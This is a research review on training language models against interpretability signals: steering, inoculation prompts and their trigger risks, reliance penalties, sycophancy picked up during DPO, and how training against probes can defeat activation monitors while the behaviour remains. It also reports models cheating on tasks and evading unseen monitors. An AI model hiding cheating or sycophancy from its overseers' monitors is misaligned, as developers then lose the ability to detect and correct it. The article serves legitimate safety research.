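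Tang and colleagues also tried inference-time steering, which brought both traits below 6% on every model. But they applied it to the original models, which had never learned the traits from the fine-tuning data, so these figures don't show that inference-time steering works better.

### Who can switch it off?

A provider can turn inference-time steering on for some users and off for others. But if the provider publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the steering code. The effects of preventative steering, by contrast, stay in the weights and reach every user.

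A developer can undo training by keeping a copy of the old weights. Grant and colleagues train only small matrices that add to the original weights, a common technique called LoRA, so detaching those matrices restores the original model. But undoing the training also removes everything else the model learned from it, whereas removing an inference-time vector leaves that learning in place.

Steering at inference time adds almost no computation. Adding a vector takes a few thousand additions per token, compared with the billions of operations the model already performs, and folding the vector into a bias requires no extra operations. Preventative steering needs no extra step after training, but changing its strength means training again. Other inference-time methods can require more computation, such as the probes and corrections that produced most of Prasad and colleagues' reduction in made-up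 claims.

A model trained with inoculation prompting may learn to show the trait whenever it sees the inoculation prompt, which would give users who type that prompt control the developer didn't intend. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, so this is a practical concern. In the paper's experiments with harmful advice, typing the prompt brought misalignment back in 12% to 32% of answers from models trained with an improved version of inoculation.

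That version comes from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026), which found that after ordinary inoculation prompting, the model still shows some of the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts and loses some desirable behaviour. The paper's remedy is to pair a small set of examples without the trait with varied ordinary prompts, and show them to the model more often than the others. When these clean examples made up 5% of the dataset and 25% of what the model saw, the method reduced the unwanted trait and preserved more of the desirable one.

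They also trained models to show the trait only when the prompt included a password. A provider could then remove the password from most users' requests, which gives some control per user even though the trait is in the weights. However, Africa and Holmes found that variants of the password could still bring out the trait.

Preventative steering doesn't use a training prompt that a user could later type to bring out the trait. Samyani and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt usually brought out less of the trait after preventative steering than after inoculation, although the two were about equal in one experiment. A commenter on their post questioned whether some of the differences were statistically significant, because the misalignment tests used only eight questions and misalignment rates without either defence were as low as 1.4%. The sycophancy and language experiments don't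 depend on those eight questions.

### Learned in training, used at inference time

Some steering methods use training to find an edit that then acts at inference time. BiPO, which optimises a steering vector while the model's weights stay frozen, is one. Another is representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It trains a small module that edits activations inside a frozen model. With a single direction, the edit is

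h′ = h + (w · h + c − v · h)v,

where v is a unit vector and training chooses v, w and the constant c. The module removes the current projection onto v and writes w · h + c in its place.

Both basic steering operations are special cases. If w and c are zero, the edit is h − (v · h)v, which removes the projection of h onto v. If w equals v, the edit is h + cv, which adds a constant steering vector that an engineer could fold into a bias. In general, the module reads h and writes to it, and it has to stay attached for the behaviour to last.

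A developer can also use such a module only during training. Bhalla and colleagues included ReFT among the steering tools they tried while training Llama on Dolci. Africa and Holmes do something similar with an invented token. They first freeze the model and train only the numbers that represent the token, about 20 kilobytes, so that it stands for the unwanted trait. They then fine-tune the model with the token in place of the inoculation prompt, and delete the token before deployment so that users can't type it.

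In the informative comparisons, the ordinary English prompt then produced misalignment in at most 8% of answers from models trained on reckless advice about sports, finance or medicine, or on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. An automated prompt search with access to the weights brought back much of the behaviour on a Gemma model and some of it on an OLMo model, but not on Qwen.

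## What if the training loss is computed on the activations themselves?

A developer can also add a term to the training loss that depends directly on the model's activations. The term can pull the activations towards a target or penalise how much a decision depends on one direction in them. These methods don't fit well under probes, activation steering or reward models. They read activations, as a probe does, and many of them use the same vectors as steering. But the developer adds nothing to the activations of the finished model, and training doesn't require a reward for each response.

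### Pulling activations towards a target

LoRRA, the method by Zou and colleagues that trains small weight matrices, works this way. To make a model more honest, they run the frozen original model on each training text with the prompt "Give a truthful answer" and again with the prompt "Give an untruthful answer". The difference between the two activations is a contrast vector c. If h₀ is the original model's activation under a neutral prompt, the target is

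h₀ + αc + βv,

where v is an optional fixed vector for the concept, and α and β set the strengths. The loss is the distance between this target and the activation of the model in training, added up over several layers. It counts only the tokens of the response. The model therefore learns to compute by itself roughly the activations that steering would have produced.

Zou and colleagues tested the result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The training texts were general instructions and answers, unrelated to the test. These are the percentages of questions that two Llama 2 chat models answered correctly:

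| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Fixed steering vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector, computed for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

LoRRA achieved about two thirds of the contrast vector's gain but adds almost no computation when the model runs, whereas the contrast vector needs more than three times the usual amount. LoRRA also modestly reduced the smaller model's immoral and power-seeking behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games. Averaged over 30 games, the model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward barely changed.

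Later methods use other targets, such as the random noise that some developers substitute for activations on harmful inputs. A 2026 method by Libon and colleagues sets a limit instead of a target. A probe gives each token a harmfulness score z, and the token costs

max(0, 1 + z).

The loss is 3 for a probe score of 2, 0.5 for a score of −0.5, and zero for any score of −1 or lower. The score stays attached to the computation graph, so the gradient flows through the probe into the policy's activations. The researchers refit the probe after every update.

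Fel and colleagues compared this loss with their own probe reward, which had cut the harmfulness of answers to about 0.01. At the checkpoints they selected, the loss on activations reduced harmfulness from 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 on Llama. It reduced harmfulness less than the probe reward did, but Mistral still answered 91% of unseen safe prompts, compared with 67% after the probe reward. Without refitting the probe, harmfulness was still 0.53 to 0.62 after 50 updates.

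A low loss can also be misleading. In these experiments, the loss excluded any token whose activation vector was more than twice as long as the original model's median, and longer training against the probe eventually pushed activations past that limit. Those tokens then added nothing to the loss, even if the text was nonsense. After 1,000 updates, Mistral answered one harmful request with a string of meaningless fragments.

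### Penalising what a decision depends on

All of these losses specify what the activations should be like. A reliance penalty leaves that open and asks only that a decision should not depend on the concept. To apply one, Fel and colleagues split the network at a chosen layer. The part below it turns the input into an activation h, and the part above it, the readout, turns h into a number s(h). This could be a classifier's score for "waterbird" or a language model's preference for one answer over another. They measure how s responds to the concept direction v and train with

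loss = task loss + λ × average of (response)².

Squaring makes positive and negative responses equally costly. The paper lists several ways to measure the response, including two based on the gradient of s:

- Gradient: ∇s(h) · v
- Gradient times input: (∇s(h) · v)(h · v)

The gradient form measures how fast the score changes as the activation moves along v. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the activation's projection onto v, which estimates how much the concept contributes to the score for this input.

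In the flattery example, v was (0.6, 0.8) and the flattering answer's activation was (3, 1). Suppose a linear readout scores answers with s(h) = w · h and w = (2, 1), so this answer scores 7. The gradient of a linear function is just its weights, so the gradient response is

w · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

The projection of (3, 1) onto v is 2.6, so the gradient-times-input response is 2 × 2.6 = 5.2. The squared penalties are 4 and about 27.

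Training can remove both penalties by subtracting 2v from w, which gives (0.8, −0.6). Now w · v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so both responses are zero for every answer. The flattering answer scores 1.8, all of it from the part of the activation perpendicular to v. The activation is still (3, 1) and a flattery probe would still read 2.6, but the readout no longer uses that information.

For a linear readout on fixed activations that vary along v, both penalties are zero only if w · v is zero. Fel and colleagues also prove that if at least one of the readouts that do best on the task ignores v, adding a penalty of any strength λ selects exactly the best readouts that ignore v. In that case, the penalty only chooses among readouts with the same task loss. If none of the best readouts ignores v, the developer has to give up some performance on the task to get one that does.

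The penalty has to be on the gradient of the score. Some earlier methods penalised the gradient of the task loss instead. With squared error, that gradient is the error times w, so it is zero for a classifier that fits every training example exactly, even if the classifier relies entirely on the concept.

Because the penalty contains a gradient, training requires the gradient of a gradient. Standard software can compute this with a second backward pass, without building the full matrix of second derivatives.

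The two forms differ more when the layers below the split are also trained. Gradient times input contains the projection h · v, so training these layers can lower the penalty by making the projection smaller, and the model may then stop representing the concept. Penalising the plain gradient has little or no such effect. A developer who wants the model to keep recognising a concept can block the gradient through h · v.

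### Why can't an outside judge measure reliance?

Suppose every waterbird in a training set appears over water and every landbird over land. A classifier that relies on the bird and one that relies on the background give the same answer on every training image, so a judge who sees only the images and answers can't tell them apart. The same is true of the résumé screener discussed earlier.

Someone without access to the model's internals could test whether the classifier relies on the background by running it again on a landbird over water. This requires a new input that changes only the feature being tested, which is easy enough with pasted photographs but much harder with a résumé or a conversation. The reliance penalty instead changes the feature inside the model, at every training step. But this can also change more than one feature. If a gender direction also tracks age, the model would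 be penalised for relying on either.

Some newer tools use one model to describe another model's activations in words. Fel and colleagues warn that these descriptions may reflect what the describing model knows rather than what the other model is using.

### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues built the bird problem by pasting 2,066 birds onto backgrounds that always matched their class. The test set had 256 other birds, each on both land and water. They report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%.

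They estimated the background direction by a difference of means, using images of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without bird labels. After ordinary training of the whole image model, DINOv2, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. Reliance penalties at the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three runs, and penalties at an earlier layer raised it to between 86% and 94%. Some of the last-layer penalties left the background easy to read from the activations.

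The information that the background was irrelevant came from the person who chose the direction and from the 64 paired birds, since nothing in the training set could show it. Supplying it is still far less work than collecting labelled counterexamples for every class.

When the image model was frozen, removing the background direction from the activations worked about as well as the penalties. Reliance penalties have a clearer advantage when a developer wants a more specific rule. Fel and colleagues trained a readout for golf balls to rely on the tee if there was one and on the ball otherwise, by switching penalties on and off according to which features were active in an image. Masking the tee lowered the readout's score for "golf ball" by about 27%, while masking the ball in the same images lowered it by about 7%.

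### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain and miss patients who don't have one yet. Fel and colleagues trained a linear readout on 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same readout trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, so the task is hard even without the shortcut.

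Penalising reliance on a drain direction closed most of this gap, and so did removing the direction. The researchers then tried to find the shortcut without specifying in advance what it was. They split the image model's activations into 12,288 features with a sparse autoencoder and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at the X-rays on which each feature was most active and rated how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue. Its instructions didn't mention that drains predicted the diagnosis. It picked out drains, but also heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

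The researchers used the highest-rated features to sort images into those with and without spurious cues, and derived eight directions from the differences. Penalising reliance on all eight matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases. Several directions may have worked better than one because drains vary in side and position.

I wouldn't read much into "exceeded", because each test group had only 25 patients and a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The procedure also used some drain labels, which a hospital that didn't know about the shortcut wouldn't have. The researchers used them to balance the set that the sorted images came from, and to choose the penalty's settings on validation data.

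### Sycophancy from data that doesn't look sycophantic

In the bird and X-ray experiments, anyone who inspected the training images could have noticed the shortcut. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a case where inspecting the data doesn't help. They challenged models' correct answers to factual multiple-choice questions with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that changed from right to wrong. For OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, the training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

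Only 4% of the training examples had more than one turn. A text search found 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none of them showed the model giving in. A judge model found agreement with users in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the preferred answers did not agree with users more often in general either.

The cause seems to be the models that wrote the answers. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model is 22.5 times more sycophantic by the same measure. DPO trains a model to be more like one writer and less like the other, and this can apparently transfer habits that the answers don't show. Blank and colleagues found a sycophancy rate of 35% when they trained on this half alone, and 0.6% when they swapped its preferred and rejected answers. Across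 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

Removing the 60,000 examples that best matched a sycophancy vector didn't help. The signal is spread so widely that a random 75,000 examples from this half were enough to produce the full effect.

Fel and colleagues applied the reliance penalty to this half of the data. Their readout was the preference margin, or how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The direction was the difference in mean activations between replies that gave in to a challenge and replies that held firm. They had first tested candidate vectors by steering with them, and the best one could move the share of changed answers anywhere from 0% to 90%.

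The goal was a model that kept the benchmark gains from DPO but was no more sycophantic than before training. Gradient times input came very close on both counts, and preventative steering with the same direction did moderately well. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and the reward adjustment mentioned earlier did little better than a lower learning rate. Gradient times input also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, at similar penalty strengths.

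The change was concentrated in a few layers. Putting five adjacent layers from the model trained with the penalty into the ordinary DPO model recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and barely changed benchmark scores. The layers just below the split worked best.

### Why did gradient times input work?

Fel and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful methods need the data to contain some sign of the behaviour that they can discount. For example, the reward correction in *Anatomy of Post-Training* depends on how much more strongly steering favours the preferred answer than the rejected one. If steering favours both equally, the correction is zero and the model trains as usual.

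A reliance penalty can be nonzero even when two answers have the same projection onto v. With the same readout w = (2, 1), if both projections are 1, the concept adds 2 to each score. A correction based on the difference between the scores would be zero, because the concept's contributions cancel. The gradient-times-input penalty is still 4 for each answer, because the score would change if the projection changed.

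According to Fel and colleagues, gradient times input and preventative steering instead greatly change the direction of the gradient, so that the weights move only in directions that aren't sycophantic. They base this on Grant and colleagues' work on preventative steering and the "evil" persona. They don't report measuring the gradient's direction in the OLMo experiment, so this part remains a hypothesis.

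Two other reliance penalties that failed on OLMo are also hard to explain this way. One adds random noise along v and penalises any change in the score, and the other replaces the projection with that of a different example. For a linear readout, both penalties are zero under the same condition as gradient times input. The replacement penalty might fail because the projections in this dataset hardly vary. But the size of the noise doesn't depend on the data, so a lack of visible sycophancy can't easily explain why the noise penalty failed. Measuring how each penalty changes the gradient, at strengths that reduce learning equally, would help to settle this.

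Preventative steering's partial success is also a little surprising, because with a linear readout, adding a constant multiple of v to every activation changes every score by the same amount. If the readout has a bias, training can adjust it to absorb the change without changing w. Steering must therefore have worked through the nonlinear layers or through the weights below the split, and the experiment doesn't show which.

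A developer may be able to avoid the problem by changing who writes the data. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy rose less than half as much when a judge model chose the preferred and rejected answers from a varied pool of writers. They recommend using writers with similar levels of sycophancy.

The sycophancy measure doesn't test whether a model accepts valid corrections. It starts only from correct answers, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. At least one version of Fel and colleagues' direction came only from conversations of this kind, so it might represent changing one's answer in general. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that efforts to reduce sycophancy can also make models worse at accepting valid corrections. It tests separate steering directions for yielding without good reason and for updating on good evidence,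 and explores whether making them perpendicular reduces the interference between them. Having a user correct the OLMo models' wrong answers, and give a reason each time, would show whether the reliance penalty has this side effect.

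## Does a probe still measure the same thing after training against it?

A developer who trains a model against a probe may also want to use that probe to monitor the finished model. The probe then serves as both a training signal and a monitor, so it belongs in two rows of the earlier table of plain cases. But its scores are no longer independent of the training. If training has pushed down a flattery probe's scores, the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the model has stopped flattering or flatters as much as before with activations that the probe no longer detects.

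Fel and colleagues use "circumvention" for training that changes a model's activations so that the probe misses a concept the model still represents. Some researchers call this "obfuscation", but Fel and colleagues avoid that word because it suggests an intent to conceal. Gradient descent can defeat a probe without any such intent, because shifting the activations lowers the loss.

### Five levels of monitoring

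"The probe fails" and "the concept is gone" are different claims. To separate them, Fel and colleagues test a trained model with five monitors, each of which keeps less of the original linear probe:

| Level | Monitor | What may differ from the original probe | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe | Nothing | The existing monitor still works |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe | Direction | The layer still encodes the concept linearly |
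| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe | Direction and type of probe | The layer still contains the information in some form |
| 4 | Probe on another layer | Direction, type and layer | The information is somewhere in the model |
| 5 | Another model, which reads the input or output | Everything | The concept is visible from outside |

A good result at level 5 doesn't show that the trained model represents the concept at all.

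Refitting a probe requires labelled examples. A developer can run the trained model on the old labelled texts and fit a new probe to the new activations, which takes little compute. However, this tests the new probe only on the forms of the behaviour that the old texts contain.

### Where did the background go?

The bird classifiers from the previous section show how the levels work. Fel and colleagues trained them not to rely on the background, then checked whether probes could still tell water from land. They found three ways the original direction can stop working.

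When the researchers kept penalising the original direction while the whole network trained, the average difference between activations for water and land backgrounds turned away from that direction. The classifier stopped responding to changes along the old direction, but the network now encoded the background along a new one, which a refitted linear probe can detect. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore recomputed the direction every 100 steps. It needs recomputing more often when it moves faster, which happens when the learning rate is high or when using the background would still improve the classifier's predictions a lot.

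The network can also stop encoding the background. When training penalised gradient times input, with regular updates, the average activations for water and land merged within each class of bird, and even a refitted nonlinear probe failed at the last layer. Penalising the plain gradient left the averages apart, and the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly. A probe's failure doesn't prove that no information remains, since a more powerful probe might find some. But the probe here was more powerful than the part of the network above it, so that part probably couldn't use the background either.

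In the remaining case, only a nonlinear probe can read the background. The researchers applied LEACE at layer 9 while the network trained. LEACE, a 2023 method, edits activations so that their average is the same with and without a concept. The original direction's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98.

For example, suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for water and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for land, with each pair equally likely. Both classes average (0, 0), and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for water and −1 for land, so a probe that can multiply them can classify every example correctly.

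The network's next layer can use this information too. Many networks contain a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum

ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂)

is 2 for both water activations and 0 for both land activations, so a linear probe on the next layer would work again. In the bird model, linear probes recovered within two layers. A developer who tested only linear probes at layer 9 would have wrongly concluded that the network had lost the background.

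### Why a removed concept comes back

Fel and colleagues explain the movement with a small linear model. An encoder turns the input into an activation, an edit removes the activation's component along v, and a readout with weights w makes a prediction from what is left. The unwanted feature has value x, and the encoder writes it along a vector a, so the feature adds xa to the activation. At the start, a lies along v, so the edit removes the feature completely.

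Training then changes a at the rate

−(average of δx) × (w − (v · w)v),

where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. The last factor is the part of the readout's weights that the edit doesn't block. Nothing pushes a along v, but if x would help the prediction, training writes it along the directions the readout still uses.

Take v = (1, 0), a = (1, 0) and w = (2, 1), so the unblocked part of w is (0, 1). Suppose the best prediction would include 0.5x, so the average of δx is −0.5 just after the edit. Training moves a in the direction (0, 1), and a might soon be (1, 0.1). The edit still removes the first entry, but the second remains and adds 0.1x to the prediction. A probe along v reads zero on the edited activation, while a refitted probe finds the feature along (0, 1).

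The new direction is one that the readout already used for legitimate features, so erasing it soon afterwards can remove useful information as well.

Updating the edit more often would seem to solve the problem. The researchers tried this in a small residual network, removing the newly found direction every K steps. For each setting they measured how much of the variation in the unwanted feature a probe could explain (R², where 1 is perfect):

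| Steps between updates | Linear probe's R² | Accuracy just after a new removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | About 0.50 |
| 10 or fewer | At most 0.014 | 0.80 |

With slow updates, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the feature each time. Removing that encoding reduced accuracy to chance, below the 0.65 that was possible without the feature. With fast updates, the linear encoding had no time to return, and the network learned a nonlinear one instead, roughly the feature multiplied by a legitimate feature, as in the water and land example. A nonlinear probe recovered the feature with an R² of 0.99, and the network's accuracy was almost as high as with no removal. The network could use this encoding only because it had a nonlinear layer above the edit. With a linear readout, the information was still there, but accuracy fell to 0.50.

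Although this was a single run of a toy network, it gives some support to the common worry that constantly refitting a linear probe during training puts pressure on everything a linear probe could read.

### What probes could still read in language models

The effect was mildest in the sycophancy experiment. After DPO with the gradient-times-input penalty, the original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A refitted linear probe classified the examples perfectly throughout training. The sycophancy direction moved mostly in the first steps and then settled.

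In the experiments with probe rewards, the result depended mainly on whether gradients flowed through the score. The first row below gives balanced accuracy for detecting forbidden tool calls on Countdown after 150 updates, and the second gives AUROC for detecting harmful answers after 50 updates:

| Experiment | Original probe before training | Original probe, attached score | Original probe, detached score | Refitted linear probe after attached training |
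|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

On Countdown, a balanced accuracy of 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing. All versions of the reward had almost eliminated peeking, so behaviour alone would not have revealed that one of them had ruined the monitor. The detached column for Countdown includes the frozen reader.

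Fel and colleagues took these measurements on fixed texts. For Countdown they used transcripts the original model had written, and for harmfulness they used answers from a dataset. The results therefore show that the trained models still represent familiar examples of the behaviour in a way a probe can read, but not whether a refitted probe would catch a new form of cheating that a policy learned during training. Testing this on Countdown would be difficult, because the trained policies hardly ever cheated.

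### Is it the updating or the gradient?

The harmfulness experiment compared training with a frozen reader to training with a probe that the researchers refitted after every update. At the checkpoints they selected, the original probe's AUROC was 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama after training with the frozen reader, and 0.64 and 0.52 after training with the updated probe. This comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen reader used a difference of means and a detached score, whereas the updated probe was a trained classifier with an attached score.

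Further runs separate these explanations. When the researchers recomputed a difference of means on the policy after every update and detached its score, training preserved the original probe as well as it did with the frozen reader. Attached training damaged the original probe whether the probe used in training was fixed or updated. The damage nearly disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of probe for a detached reward.

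In a more direct test, they started with a loss that used the frozen reader and affected the policy only through its token probabilities, then added an attached penalty from a fixed probe on the policy's own activations. On Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.82 without the added penalty and 0.67 with it. The drop on Llama was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.84 without the penalty and 0.74 with it. Each setting had only one run, but together the results point strongly to the attached gradient as the main cause.

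Detaching the score isn't a guarantee, however, because Wong and colleagues found that ordinary reward penalties can also degrade a probe.

Longer training made the attached method look worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, which means it usually ranked safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Switching to an original probe at a different layer wouldn't have helped much. The training penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards because the gradient passes through all the earlier layers. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers.

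Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04 to this, about the same as in a model trained without any harmfulness penalty. So the harmfulness information had moved without becoming nonlinear, even though the researchers refitted the training probe after every update. The toy network's nonlinear encoding may need longer training or other conditions that these runs lacked.

### A direction can rotate without breaking the probe

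Fel and colleagues show that measuring how far a concept's direction has turned is an unreliable way to check a probe without labels of the behaviour. On Mistral, attached training turned the difference of means for harmfulness by up to 62 degrees. Training with the frozen reader also turned it by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still worked almost as well as before.

A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weight vector. Suppose that vector is (1, 0), and the difference between the average harmful and safe activations changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The difference has turned by 45 degrees, but the probe's average scores for the two classes are still 1 apart. If the spread of scores within each class also stays the same, the probe separates the classes as well as before.

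The same thing happens in training that doesn't involve probes. In October 2026, Tsatsos, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works when a developer builds a new model from an old one. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two models built from each: the developer's chat model and a "distilled" reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1.

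The successors' harmfulness directions had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests (such as how to kill a Python process) deliberately contain alarming words. On a separate set of 2,474 prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The amount of rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. In the distilled models, the harmfulness direction had turned about as much as 38 control directions unrelated to safety.

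Tsatsos also compared each transferred probe with one trained on the successor's own activations. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, the old probe should keep a share cos θ of the separation between safe and harmful prompts, which he calculated as 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The old probes kept 88% to 98%.

This suggests that large changes to a model don't necessarily break a probe if training doesn't reward a lower probe score. But the comparison with training against a probe is loose, because the models, tasks and probes were all different. Tsatsos couldn't study reinforcement learning, because the available models trained with it had barely changed from their base models. A stable AUROC also doesn't mean that an old alarm threshold still gives the same false alarm rate.

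The probes that carried over to the changed model were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful. On the separate set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on the separate set. A probe that relies on wording may survive a change of model more easily than one that detects something subtler.

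### Should these signals stay out of training?

Some researchers think developers should not use interpretability in training at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, drew this rule from an OpenAI paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes an earlier version of the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

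On this view, developers should use interpretability as a test set, the data held back to check a finished model. A company that trains only on behaviour can still look inside the model for problems that the behaviour doesn't show, but it loses that check if it also trains on the model's internals until the probes detect nothing. Critics also worry that companies will adopt any technique that appears to stop cheating, without first proving that it hasn't just made the cheating undetectable.

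Others expect alignment to depend on this kind of training. Rewarding good outputs doesn't control how a model produces them, and a deceptive model could earn the same rewards as an honest one. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and his co-authors work, makes a related argument in *Intentional Design*. It compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which doesn't correct itself. It proposes using interpretability to measure and correct what a model learns during training.

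Supporters also argue that reinforcement learning against an accurate probe mostly reinforces honesty. Suppose half of 100 responses cheat, and a probe judges 98% of both kinds correctly. It clears 49 honest responses and one that cheats, so almost none of the difference between high and low scores comes from its mistakes. By contrast, if the score is attached, meaning that gradients flow through the probe, a small shift in the activations is enough to raise it. That shift is usually easier to learn than a new way of solving the task.

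This fits the difference between attached and detached scores, but the argument depends on an accurate probe. A probe that caught only half of the cheating would leave 25 cheating responses unflagged, along with the 49 honest ones. The argument also applies best at the start of training. If the probe always misses the same kind of cheating and the task rewards it, that kind can become more common as training continues.

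In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam of Goodfire describe how they hope to avoid this problem. They expect training to find a way around any barrier to something the loss rewards, so they try to make the behaviour they want the easiest thing to learn. In their work on made-up claims, they ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, hoping it would be easier for the policy to learn to stop inventing facts than to evade detection.

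The strength of the objection also depends on the choice of reader. Developers have trained policies against standard reward models for years, and those are also linear probes, but on separate networks. The policy can influence their scores only through its text, as with a frozen reader. The test-set argument therefore applies most strongly to probes on the policy's own activations, especially those with attached scores.

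Several proposals would restrict training against probes without banning it. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would allow the training if the company ran its safety evaluations on the version from before the training, trusted the new version no more than the old one, and kept the old version as widely available as the new one. These conditions protect the evidence about the old version. They provide less evidence about any bad behaviour that the new version picks up later, and the proposal warns that repeated rounds of capabilities training and probe training would select for behaviour that probes miss.

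A developer can also train against one set of probes and audit with another. A held-out probe for the same concept that uses the same examples and a nearby layer is a weak check, since attached training on harmfulness defeated the original probes at most layers. Probes for related concepts, nonlinear probes, or a different interpretability method would be better. Even these may not be enough, because McGuinness and colleagues, whose work Fel and colleagues cite, report that language models can learn to evade activation monitors they haven't encountered.

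Holding probes back from training also doesn't remove all pressure on them, because developers react to what they find. Suppose each training run has a 60% chance of producing an acceptable model, a 30% chance of producing a misaligned one that the audit catches, and a 10% chance of producing a misaligned one that it misses. If the developer discards models that fail and retrains until one passes, the released model has a 10/70, or about 14%, chance of being misaligned. Training on the signal would be safer only if it led to hidden misalignment less than 14% of the time. Nobody knows these numbers for a real system, and the calculation would change if the developer stopped after a failed audit. Fel and colleagues point out that developers already put indirect pressure on monitors when they adjust rewards in response to cheating they have observed.

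*In (highly contingent!) defense* discusses a more ambitious idea, which is to separate the part of a system that forms beliefs from the part that learns what to value. A reward computed from the beliefs would then train only the values, so it couldn't directly change the representations it was computed from. Today's language models have no such division. In a discussion of *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a commenter argues that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards would make problems worse while others might help, and that researchers still lack a theory that predicts which ones would help.

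The experiments so far can't settle the dispute for the largest models. Fel and colleagues tested models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, Booth reported in TIME's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire also rents out interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told TIME that the method could be a breakthrough, but that its use will depend partly on whether the improvements justify the human effort of finding and interpreting a model's internal patterns. A developer who wants to keep a working monitor has to repeat part of that effort after training, since recovering what the original probe had lost often required a refitted probe in these experiments.
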